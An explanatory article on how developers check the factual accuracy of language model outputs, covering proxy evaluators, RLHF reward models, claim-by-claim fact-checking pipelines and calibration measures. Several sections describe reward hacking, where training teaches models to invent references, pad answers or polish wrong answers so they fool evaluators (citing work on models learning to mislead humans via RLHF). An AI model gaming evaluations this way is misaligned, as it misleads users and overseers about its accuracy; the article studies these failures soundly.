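# How developers verify the factual accuracy of language model outputs when evaluators reward apparent success

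## What a factual check can and cannot measure

Language models are computer programs that generate text, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Much of that text consists of claims, which are statements that are true or false and can be checked individually. Developers check claims to learn how often a model errs, and they use the results to train the model and to decide which version to release. The ideal check compares each claim with the ground truth, which is the answer that a trusted and usually expensive procedure has established as correct. Nobody has run such a procedure for most of what a model writes, so developers use cheaper checks. They search for documents that support the claim, look at the probability the model assigns to it, or ask an evaluator, either a person or another program, to judge it.

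Factual checks rely on substitutes for the truth, which agree with it often enough to be useful. When they disagree, a hallucination (a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by its cited source) can score well. The output is then an apparent success, because the score records only that it passed the evaluation.

### One sentence, four questions

Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI* reports that in the spring of 2024 Google's Gemini told users that bixonimania is a condition caused by excessive exposure to blue light and advised them to see an ophthalmologist.

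The sentence has always been false. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher in Sweden, made up the disease to see whether chatbots would repeat it.

Whether the evidence supports the sentence is a separate question, and the answer has changed over time. A claim is supported if the documents a checker retrieved back it. Osmanovic Thunström's team had published two blog posts and put two fake studies on a preprint server, where scientists post work before other experts have reviewed it. A checker who retrieved one of those studies in mid-2024 would have had to mark the sentence supported. The server has since taken both studies down, Smithsonian Magazine reports, and a search today is likely to turn up articles about the hoax.

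A developer can in principle measure a model's confidence in a sentence, because language models assign probabilities to words. The sentence's probability depends on the text the model learned from and any documents a search has given it. If the model had two studies of bixonimania and nothing to contradict them, it would probably assign a high probability to a claim about the disease. Tone is also a poor guide to accuracy. Although bixonimania has no patients, the Perplexity answer engine gave its prevalence as one person in 90,000.

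Finally, an evaluator with no medical training and a few minutes to spare would probably approve the sentence, because it names a cause and came with sensible advice. Specialists can make the same mistake. A peer-reviewed paper cited one of the fake studies and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, and the journal retracted the paper only after *Nature* contacted it. A reader who took more time could have noticed that the suffix "mania" belongs to psychiatry and that the acknowledgments in the fake research thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy.

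So one sentence was false, supported, probably likely by the model's lights, and easy to approve. Other claims give other combinations.

In 2012, the novelist Philip Roth tried to correct Wikipedia's entry on his novel *The Human Stain*. The entry linked the book to the life of the writer Anatole Broyard, but Roth said it grew out of something that had happened to a friend, a Princeton professor, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Philip Roth encounters trouble editing his own Wikipedia page* relates. An administrator turned the correction down with the words "we require secondary sources", which Roth quoted in *An Open Letter to Wikipedia*. If Roth was right about his own book (and that rests on his word), his claim was true but had no available evidence. The refusal was still reasonable. As Cory Doctorow argued in a column that Craphound (2012) excerpts, Wikipedia's editors could not know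 that the person writing to them was Roth, and editors ten years later would have even less to go on. Once *The New Yorker* published the letter, editors had a source to cite, and volunteers amended the entry soon afterward, according to The World (2016).

A false claim can also have many sources. In February 2012, a student edited Wikipedia to say that his friend Alan MacMasters had invented the electric toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. More than a dozen books, the *Daily Mirror* and a Scottish government website repeated the claim, according to BBC's *Alan MacMasters*. The student kept adding details to the article, waited for the media to repeat them, and then cited the media. The hoax lasted until 2022, when a fifteen-year-old thought the inventor's photograph looked edited. Until then, a checker who counted sources would have grown more certain each year, even though every source led back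 to the student's joke.

A false claim can also be entirely made up. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" and got three wrong answers, "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", "Perfect Guard Group Buy" and the name of an investment fund, "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund". A reader who checks only whether the initials match will reject the fund and accept the other two, because a quick check catches only the errors it happens to test for.

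### Why ground truth is expensive

Settling a single claim can take a lot of research. To find out who invented the toaster, a BBC reporter spoke to toaster collectors in Europe and the United States and to museum curators before naming Frank Shailor, who submitted a patent for General Electric in 1909. Shailor's was the first patent for a commercially successful toaster, which is a narrower claim than having invented the toaster. Who "invented the toaster" depends on what one counts as inventing it, which research can't settle.

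Research datasets require similar effort. In QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages (around 5,000 tokens each, a token being a word or a piece of one), three to five people working without a time limit determine each correct answer. If a chatbot's answer on a medical topic contains forty claims and an expert needs ten minutes to check each one, checking the whole answer takes nearly seven hours. Checking ten thousand such answers, a modest number for training, would take the expert more than thirty working years. The claims also have to be distinct enough to check, and Kalai and colleagues point out that when a response contains several vague claims, it is hard even to define what counts as a hallucination.

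Obscure facts are hard to check for another reason. Some appear only in one obituary or in the notes of one town meeting. The checker has to find that document, and has nothing to compare it with if it is wrong. Recent facts have the same problem until somebody else writes about them. Other questions have answers that the checker cannot get, such as the birthday of a person who has never made it public. Where experts still disagree, a checker who marks a claim "true" or "false" is taking a side.

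### How scores shape a model

This drawback would matter less if developers used the scores only to describe their models, but they also use them to shape the models. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) divide building a chatbot into three steps.

In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure computes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 0.5 and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty. This rewards resemblance to the training text, but no step checks whether a sentence is true. A model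 can learn to produce falsehoods even from text that contains none, for statistical reasons that belong with the discussion of scoring rules.

Applying the finished predictor over and over, one token at a time, gives the second step, a base model that can already carry on a conversation of sorts. The third step, post-training, turns it into something people would want to use, and a common method there is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning a model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and the procedure makes high-scoring outputs more probable in future. In RLHF the scores come from people by a roundabout route:

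1. People evaluate a set of the model's outputs, often by looking at two answers to the same question and picking the better one.
2. The developer trains a second program, the reward model, to imitate those judgements. It takes a question and an answer and returns a number.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well.

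Scores also affect models outside the training loop. Kalai and colleagues note that developers in effect optimize for scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms, and that evaluations inform which models get deployed. An evaluation that isn't used in training can therefore still select for whatever it rewards, as when a team builds eight versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best.

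### Three rewards

A good score can thus mean several things. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three of them before testing how RLHF affects human evaluators. Each is a rule that takes a question and an answer and returns a number.

The developer wants outputs to be correct. Establishing correctness typically takes experts, often several, working without a time limit, so it costs too much to do at scale.

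In practice, developers collect a human rating, usually from one person working under time pressure. Such raters take shortcuts and miss subtle errors. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that they tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long.

**The automatic proxy** is the score that training uses, because even hurried humans are too slow to rate every output. In RLHF, it is the reward model, which learns from human ratings and so reproduces their weaknesses. It may also add some of its own.

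The sentence about bixonimania has a correctness of 0. A hurried rater might well give it 1, and a reward model trained on such ratings might give it 0.9. Training would use only the 0.9. A developer can also base the proxy on something other than approval, such as the share of an answer's claims that retrieved documents support, or the model's confidence. These proxies also differ from correctness, but in different ways.

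### Counting an evaluator's mistakes

An evaluator can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). The many publications that repeated the toaster story made the first error and, if Roth was right, Wikipedia's administrator made the second. The table uses invented numbers for an evaluator who judges 100 answers from model A.

| | Evaluator approves | Evaluator rejects | Total |
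|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 63 | 7 (false negatives) | 70 |
| Answer is wrong | 12 (false positives) | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator approves, which is 12 out of 30, or 40%. It is easy to confuse with the share of approved answers that are wrong, which is 12 out of 75, or 16%. The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that the evaluator rejects, which is 7 out of 70, or 10%. Model A's approval score of 75% is close to its true accuracy of 70% only because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel out.

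The same evaluator then judges model B, which gets 60 of 100 answers right. The evaluator again approves 90% of the correct answers, or 54. But B's wrong answers are more polished, and the evaluator approves 32 of the 40. This gives B an approval score of 86%, and a developer who picks the release by this score will pick the less accurate model. The false positive rate has risen from 40% to 80% although the evaluator and their habits are the same, so a rate that a developer measured on one model's outputs may not hold for the next model.

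### From blind spot to habit

Training can turn a model like A into one like B without anyone intending it. Suppose an evaluator never opens the references an answer cites. Given a question it cannot answer, the model makes several attempts. In one it admits it doesn't know, in another it guesses, and in a third it guesses and invents a reference. The third looks best researched and scores highest. Because the score applies to the whole answer, training makes every choice in it slightly more probable, including the choice to invent a reference. After many thousands of such adjustments, the model invents references routinely.

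This is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the proxy score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Wen and colleagues list older examples, including a boat in a computer game that circled and hit the same target repeatedly for points, and a summarizer that wrote barely readable text but scored well on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with reference summaries. Such failures are fairly harmless because anyone who looks at the output can see that it is bad and discard it. Reward hacking is more dangerous when the proxy and the human miss the same errors. Wen and colleagues observe that this is also harder for a model to achieve, because training exposes it only to the proxy and the trick has to work on people too. But a reward model imitates human judgments, so it is less surprising than it might sound that the same trick works on both.

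Optimizing a flawed score does not necessarily make a model less truthful. If the evaluator opens the references, optimization discourages the model from inventing them, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF and other methods have reduced hallucination. The effect depends largely on whether the model can more easily raise its score by getting more answers right or by making wrong answers harder to catch. When the model does not know the answer, it can only do the latter, unless the score also gives credit for admitting ignorance.

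### Error and lying

A model that gives polished wrong answers is not necessarily lying. In the ordinary sense, a person lies by asserting something they believe to be false, in order to deceive. The student who wrote MacMasters into Wikipedia lied, but the journalists who repeated his false claim presumably believed it.

A model can be in the same position as the journalists. If it learned from the fake studies that bixonimania exists, and treats the disease as real however the question is worded, its answer is only an error. The invented meanings of PGGB are more like a student's bluff in an exam, but they don't show that the models had the right answer and withheld it. A habit instilled by training also doesn't require the model to have any aim. Whether language models have beliefs in the full sense is disputed, but a developer can still check whether a model asserts a claim that its other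 answers, or its internal workings, indicate it treats as false.

A factual check compares a claim with the world, so it cannot establish whether a model is lying, which depends on what the model takes to be true. A model that asserts a false statement it treats as true would fail the check without lying, while one that asserts a true statement it treats as false, in order to mislead, would pass.

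## Checking an answer claim by claim against evidence

A long answer usually mixes true claims with false ones, so a developer learns little from a single verdict on the whole answer. A fact-checking pipeline is a program that splits an answer into claims, retrieves evidence for each one and uses it to label the claim. Language models perform most of these steps, with separate prompts for splitting the text, writing search queries and comparing a claim with the search results. The final score is usually the share of claims that the evidence supports.

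### One paragraph in six steps

Suppose a chatbot has written this:

> Albert Einstein was born in Ulm in 1879. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1922 for his theory of relativity. In 1933 he moved to the United States, where he joined the Institute for Advanced Study. He was the most likeable of the great physicists.

1. The program splits the text into claims. The first sentence contains two (a place and a year of birth), the second three (that Einstein won the prize, when, and what for), the third two and the last one, which makes eight.
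2. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone. "He won it in 1922" becomes "Albert Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1922", because a search engine has no way to tell who "he" is.
3. It drops claims that no evidence could settle. Einstein's likeability is a matter of opinion, so seven claims remain.
4. It retrieves evidence for each claim, from a fixed source such as Wikipedia or from the web.
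5. It compares each claim with its evidence and attaches a label.
6. It counts the labels.

| Claim about Einstein | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Ulm | Biographies agree | Supported |
| Born in 1879 | Biographies agree | Supported |
| Won the Nobel Prize in Physics | Nobel records | Supported |
| Won it in 1922 | He received the 1921 prize in 1922 | Supported |
| Won it for the theory of relativity | The citation names the photoelectric effect | Not supported |
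| Moved to the United States in 1933 | Biographies agree | Supported |
| Joined the Institute for Advanced Study there | Biographies agree | Supported |

Six of the seven claims are supported, which gives a score of 86%.

The claim about the prize's date could be judged either way, because the Swedish academy held the 1921 prize over for a year and gave it to Einstein in November 1922. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same claim to show how a search can go wrong, since the pages it finds mention both years and a checker can easily confuse the two. A strict checker would reject the date, lowering the score to five out of seven, or 71%.

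### Precision and F1@K

The score in the example is the factual precision of the answer. If S is the number of claims labelled supported and N the number labelled unsupported, then

factual precision = S / (S + N)

Precision takes no account of how much an answer contains. A chatbot that wrote only "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm" would score 100%. F1@K corrects for this by also giving credit for the number of supported facts, up to a limit K that the developer chooses as enough for a good answer:

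recall up to K = the smaller of S / K and 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0 if S = 0

The second formula is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. With K set to 10, four possible answers about Einstein would score as follows.

| Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0 | 100% | 0.75 |
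| 6 | 1 | 86% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 5 | 67% | 0.80 |

The answer with five unsupported claims scores higher than the answer with none because it has four more supported claims. With K set to 6, the order reverses, because the answer with six supported claims and no unsupported ones scores 1 while the longer answer still scores 0.80. The formula doesn't determine which K is right. Two developers who agree on which claims are supported can therefore rank the same two models differently if one wants short answers and the other wants thorough ones.

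### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a text into short "atomic facts" and reports the share that a trusted source supports. Its best-known test uses biographies. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which models write biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages, and each person's page is the only evidence. This makes the check easy to run and repeat, but it limits the test to people and facts that Wikipedia covers.

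SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checks claims against Google search results. It rewrites each claim to be self-contained and checks that the claim is relevant to the question. A model then writes a search query, reads the results and writes another query. After five rounds, it decides whether the results support the claim. Zheng and colleagues count up to 13 calls for one relevant claim, eight to a language model and five to the search engine.

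Yixiao Song, Yekyung Kim and Mohit Iyyer designed VeriScore, also from 2024, to extract only claims that evidence could verify, leaving out content such as opinions. Becker and colleagues used VeriScore's method of splitting answers into claims in their own pipeline for answers to general questions, because FActScore's method often produced claims with unresolved pronouns or comments about the answer itself.

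How closely these programs agree with people depends on the claims and the measure. For *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers about academic research, which took around ten hours. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported the content of a claim. SAFE agreed with their consensus 81.8% of the time.

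When most claims are supported, a program that approves nearly everything will usually agree with human annotators. Zheng and colleagues therefore report the false support rate, a false positive rate that measures the share of claims labelled unsupported by annotators that a program labels supported. They re-ran the three older designs with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the 6,954 human-labelled claims left in FaStFact-Bench after filtering. FActScore accepted 47% of the unsupported claims, VeriScore accepted 50%, and SAFE, which made the most searches, accepted 66%.

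### Where errors enter

Splitting a sentence into claims can hide a falsehood. A program that splits sentences badly might turn the one about Einstein's prize into "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1922" and "Einstein devised the theory of relativity". The original sentence was false because Einstein didn't win the prize for relativity, but neither claim includes that error, so the whole paragraph would score 100%.

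Splitting an answer into claims can also make a true statement false by dropping a qualifier, such as "commercially successful" in the claim about Frank Shailor's toaster patent. Similarly, "Einstein is said to have failed mathematics at school" accurately reports a common story, but it becomes false if "is said to have" is dropped.

Programs also differ from people in how finely they split text into claims. Zheng and colleagues compared each program's claims with the annotators' claims on FaStFact-Bench. On a scale where 100 means a full match, FActScore got 31, VeriScore 47 and SAFE 57. From the cases they inspected, the researchers suspect that the programs extract too many small or redundant claims. This affects the accuracy score because every claim counts equally. If a program treats "born in Ulm in 1879" as one claim, the Einstein paragraph scores five out of six, or 83%. If it splits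 the place and year into two claims and adds "Einstein was a physicist" and "Ulm is a city", the score rises to eight out of nine, or 89%.

SAFE checks claims against only the snippets that a search service returns, a few lines from each page. Fan and colleagues point out that the supporting passage may be in a table or footnote, in which case SAFE marks a true claim unsupported. A snippet can also contain an ambiguous phrase that seems to confirm a false claim. The program Fan and colleagues built opens the pages and PDF files, and its agreement with the students on content rises to 87.9%.

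More text does not always help, though. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) replaced ten search snippets with passages from the full text of five web pages, and the share of unsupported sentences their program caught fell from 16% to 9%. They suggest that irrelevant material in the longer text interfered with the judgement. This is compatible with Fan and colleagues' finding, because their program opened a particular cited source and picked out the passages closest to the claim, whereas a general search returns pages that may only touch on the subject.

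Even a careful comparison won't catch a false claim if the source contains the same error. Restricting the evidence to Wikipedia doesn't reliably prevent this, since the Alan MacMasters hoax began there.

The opposite problem arises when a program finds no evidence. A checker who treats "not found" as "false" would have marked Philip Roth's account of his own novel as an error. Suppose a pipeline labels ten claims from one answer and finds six supported, one contradicted and three with no evidence either way. The answer scores 60% if the pipeline counts those three as failures and 90% if it counts only contradicted claims as errors. It scores 86% if the pipeline leaves the three out, as Becker and colleagues do with claims that their program labels "not known".

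Programs are also poor at telling contradicted claims from claims with too little evidence. Wang and colleagues compared their program with VeriScore and FastFact on 2,468 sentences that all three had labelled. They measured balanced accuracy, the share of correct labels within each category, averaged over the categories. When the only labels were "supported" and "not supported", their program and VeriScore both reached about 74%. When the programs also had to separate contradicted sentences from those with too little evidence, the scores fell to 57% and 52%, where random guessing would give 33%. A developer who reads "unsupported" as "false" is therefore relying on a distinction that the programs often miss.

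### Newer systems and what they cost

The older pipelines check each claim separately, so five claims about one person lead to five sets of overlapping searches. EAVer, which Zheng and colleagues published in September 2026, groups claims about the same person or event and rates its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low. If it has high confidence in every claim in a group, it labels them without searching. Otherwise, it runs a search focused on the group and writes a short memo of what it found, which it can reuse for later claims.

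EAVer is a single model trained to carry out this whole routine. For the main version, its designers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,447 demonstrations written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Claude was given the correct labels when writing the demonstrations, but EAVer has to work without them. Before training, and without a search engine, Qwen3-8B accepted almost 90% of the unsupported claims on FaStFact-Bench, and after training it accepted 36%.

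The table compares EAVer with other methods on the same claims. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising supported and unsupported claims. The number of searches is averaged over these claims and a second test collection.

| Method | Searches per answer | False support rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% | 62.1 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% | 60.9 |
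| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% | 65.0 |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 35.9% | 74.1 |
| GPT-4.1, no search | 0 | 61.5% | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 42.1% | 72.2 |

VeriFastScore, from 2025, searches for evidence sentence by sentence and uses one trained model to extract and label the claims together. On the second collection, which its own developers built, its false support rate was 38%, compared with 42% for EAVer.

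GPT-4.1 did better at labeling claims from memory than when it ran SAFE with more than a hundred searches. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which covers only claims that match one on the annotators' list, so a program that splits text differently is scored on a somewhat different set of claims. Still, the result gives little reason to think that many searches make a label trustworthy.

When EAVer saves a search by approving a high-confidence claim without one, its "supported" label rests on the model's own confidence rather than on evidence. On the second collection, EAVer correctly labelled 85% of its high-confidence claims, 67% of its medium-confidence claims and 80% of its low-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues attribute the dip at medium confidence to familiarity. They argue that medium-confidence claims sound plausible and prompt broad searches, as with Einstein's prize,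 while obscure names lead to narrow searches and better-matched evidence.

A false support rate of 36% is also enough to distort the final score. If an answer has fifteen supported claims and five unsupported ones, its true precision is 75%. A program that labels all fifteen correctly but marks 36% of the other five as supported will give a score of about 84%.

ElementCheck, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, avoids splitting sentences where it can. It maps which of the people, things and dates in a sentence are linked by a checkable fact. If the map is connected and no two items are more than three links apart, it checks the sentence as a unit. Otherwise, it checks each link separately, with the full sentence still in view, and searches for more evidence on any link that the first search doesn't settle. This preserves qualifiers and the "for" in the sentence about Einstein's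 prize.

To test ElementCheck, its designers matched the human-labelled claims in FastFact-Bench (their spelling of the collection used to test EAVer) to the sentences they came from, which gave 5,020 sentences in 380 answers. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ElementCheck approved 87% of the supported sentences and caught 56% of the unsupported ones, a false support rate of 44%. With the stronger GPT-5.1, it caught 80% of the unsupported sentences but approved only 67% of the supported ones. Because the checker was stricter with GPT-5.1, a developer who switched to that model from GPT-4o-mini would see scores fall even if the answers stayed the same.

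The second search accounts for much of what ElementCheck catches. A version without it, which also skipped sorting sentences into simple and tangled, labelled 79% of the sentences correctly but caught only 16% of the unsupported ones. Approving every sentence would have been slightly more accurate, because about four fifths of them were supported. With the second search, ElementCheck caught 52% of the unsupported sentences.

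With GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck needed 21 searches and 26 model calls for each answer, while SAFE needed 94 searches and 125 calls. Wang and colleagues rank the systems by multiplying balanced accuracy by the share of sentences that received a label. Averaged over their three test collections, ElementCheck scored 52.4 on this measure and SAFE scored 51.6. Labelling every sentence at random would score 50, so with this model the gain was mostly in needing fewer searches and model calls. The best version of ElementCheck, which ran on a much larger Qwen model, scored 65.9.

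### High scores without better answers

Precision is easy to inflate even with a perfect checker. An answer with one true claim and one false one has a precision of 50%. If the chatbot adds eight obvious facts, such as that Germany is in Europe, precision rises to 90% even though the false claim remains. Repeating the true claim eight times has the same effect unless the program removes duplicates. F1@K can even encourage padding, because each added true claim counts towards K. With K at 10, adding the eight facts raises the answer's score from 0.17 to 0.90. A model can produce padded answers without being trained on the score, but such training rewards padding.

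SAFE's relevance check removes some padding, but an obvious fact about the right subject would still pass. Fan and colleagues score five randomly chosen claims from each answer, which stops long answers from dominating the total. The sample on average contains the same proportion of trivial claims as the full answer, so sampling does not correct for padding either.

Refusals can raise a score more than padding does, depending on how a developer counts them. Becker and colleagues trained a small model on answers after removing any claim the model could not consistently recall before this training. The metric as they used it treats a refusal as a fully supported answer, so a model that refused every request would score 100. Their model declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, and its FActScore was 76, although the evidence supported only 56% of the claims in the biographies it did write.

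The training improved the answers. The same model trained on the original answers refused only four times, and the evidence supported 36% of its claims. The cautious version mostly declined to write about people the other version had got wrong. But it also produced about half as many supported claims, 2,561 compared with 5,061. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against taking its higher FActScore as a sign of better factual writing at equal coverage.

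Some answers mislead without containing a false claim. A biography of Einstein might say that he left his school in Munich at fifteen without a diploma, failed the entrance examination of the Zurich polytechnic, and later took a job at a patent office. Each claim is true and easy to support, so the biography would get a precision of 100%. But a reader would conclude that Einstein was a poor student, because the biography omits that he took the examination about two years younger than usual and did very well in mathematics and physics, and that the polytechnic admitted him the following year.

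A pipeline would find no false claim here, because the false impression comes from which facts the answer includes. It could catch the problem only if it also checked for facts that a fair answer should have included. F1@K counts supported facts up to K, but it gives the missing fact about mathematics no more weight than a trivial one, such as Einstein's shoe size. Checking whole sentences helps with links between facts in the same sentence, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method only partly addresses facts that depend on several paragraphs.

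### Citations that exist and citations that support

When an answer cites sources, a checker can start from those instead of searching from scratch. But a cited source may not exist, or may not contain what the answer attributes to it. Invented sources are easier to catch because searching for the title is often enough, whereas somebody has to read a real source to see whether it supports the claim.

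Fan and colleagues built HalluHard, published in February 2026, to measure both. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

In one HalluHard example, a model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. The citation details were correct, but the model wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. HalluHard counts this claim as a hallucination because its content fails the check, even though its reference passes.

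To check a claim, the program runs up to five rounds of searches, opens web pages and PDF files, and keeps the passages closest to the claim, up to roughly 1,500 words. A model then judges the reference and the content separately. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so a model checks them for nonexistent packages and functions and judges each answer as a whole.

To save money, the team sampled 100 questions from each of the three domains with citations and checked up to five claims per answer, for at most 1,500 claims per model in each domain. The table shows the results on research questions for two leading models of the time, with and without web search. The last column, the overall hallucination rate minus the reference failure rate, shows how often the source was real but did not support the claim.

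| Model | Reference fails | Content fails | Either fails | Real source, unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% |

Web search removed most of the bad references for both models. It also halved the share of Claude's claims that cited a real source that didn't support them, but barely changed that share for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues say the likely reason is the kind of source each model chose. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, many of them PDFs that the models could not open from a link, while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages. Claude's lower error rate may therefore partly reflect easier sources rather than more careful reading.

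Averaged across the four domains, search cut Claude's hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% and GPT-5.2's from 53.8% to 38.2%. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases and Claude did slightly worse on programming.

These rates are much higher than those from SAFE-style tests. Fan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of around 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models without web search on LongFact, a collection of questions about well-documented topics. On HalluHard's research questions, GPT-5-thinking had a rate of 87.3%. Half of those questions come from papers with 30 citations or fewer, so the subjects are more obscure. The standard also differs, because HalluHard counts a true claim with the wrong reference as a hallucination, while a SAFE-style check would accept the claim if any page supported it.

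A false claim can also pass both the reference and content checks if it accurately reports a bad source, such as one of the fake studies of bixonimania.

The program's mistakes add uncertainty to all these figures. It disagreed with the students on about one content verdict in eight, and that comparison covered only ten answers, all on research questions. It also extracts only claims with a reference, so it doesn't count false claims that a model leaves uncited.

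In the three domains with citations, hallucination rates tended to rise during a conversation. A model's input includes its earlier answers, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later turns. In programming, hallucination rates tended to fall, apparently because users' requests narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function, which gives the model fewer opportunities to hallucinate.

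## Confidence and calibration

The fact-checking program EAVer skips its search when it is confident about a claim. Developers can apply the same idea to any model by measuring its confidence in each answer and saving the checks that take the most work for answers with low confidence. A confidence value is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that should be higher for answers that are more likely to be right. Developers can get this value in several ways, which can give very different numbers for the same answer.

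### Five ways to get a confidence value

The most direct source of a confidence estimate is the probability the model assigned to each token as it wrote. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Long answers get low values simply because they have more tokens. Developers often correct for this by taking the geometric mean, which is 0.71 here, although *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) notes that the correction has little theory behind it. A bigger problem is that the probability applies to one particular wording. A model may put nearly all its probability on answers that name Paris as the capital of France, but divide it among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris", so that each wording looks uncertain.

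A developer can also ask the model to end its answer with a confidence percentage, such as "90%", which the model generates as text like the rest of the answer. This works with any chatbot, but nothing ensures that the percentage matches how often the model is right unless the model was trained to make them match. In a variant called P(True), the developer shows the model an answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of the reply "true" as the confidence.

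Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so a developer can ask the same question several times and use the agreement among the answers, or self-consistency, as a measure of confidence. If a developer asks for Einstein's year of birth ten times and gets "1879" eight times, the confidence in 1879 is 0.8. Longer answers rarely match word for word, so the developer must decide what counts as agreement. One module of *SelfCheck-Eval*, a program for detecting hallucinations, counts how often the words of an answer, or close synonyms, appear in the other answers. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups.

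A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token. The simplest kind is linear, and *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) gives its formula:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the products and b, and uses the logistic function σ to turn the total into a probability that the token belongs to a hallucination. To find the weights, a developer needs many examples labeled as hallucinated or not.

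| Method | What the developer needs | Labelled answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Access to the model's probabilities | No |
| Stated percentage | A prompt | Only to train the model to state it better |
| Agreement among answers | Several answers to each question | No |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers and a program that compares meanings | No |
| Probe | Access to the model's activations | Yes |

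The last column covers only what each method needs to produce a confidence score. To check whether the scores are calibrated, developers need labelled answers whatever the method, because they have to count how often answers scored 0.8 are correct.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

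The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and its outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and answers another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right.

ECE = 100/200 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 100/200 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

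Brier = (70 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.9² + 60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6²) / 200 = 0.245

The 30 wrong answers at 90% confidence account for about half of the Brier score.

Now suppose the model gives the same 200 answers but states 65% confidence for every one. It got 130 right, which is 65%, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score also improves, to 0.2275. These percentages are perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination, which is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, so a user can't use them to tell which answers to doubt.

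Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table adds two more ways of labelling the same 200 answers.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
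|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for one half, 60% for the other | 65% | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 65% for every answer | 65% | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| 70% for one half, 60% for the other | 65% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| 51% if right, 49% if wrong | 65% | 0.49 | 0.240 | 1.00 |

Changing 90% to 70% fixes the calibration but doesn't change the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the answers. In the bottom row, an extreme case, a developer who withheld every answer below 50% would release all 130 right answers and none of the wrong ones, yet the ECE is very poor and even the Brier score is worse than for the useless 65%. The right measure depends on the purpose. Filtering answers mainly requires discrimination, while a patient who reads "90%" and decides not to see a doctor is relying on calibration.

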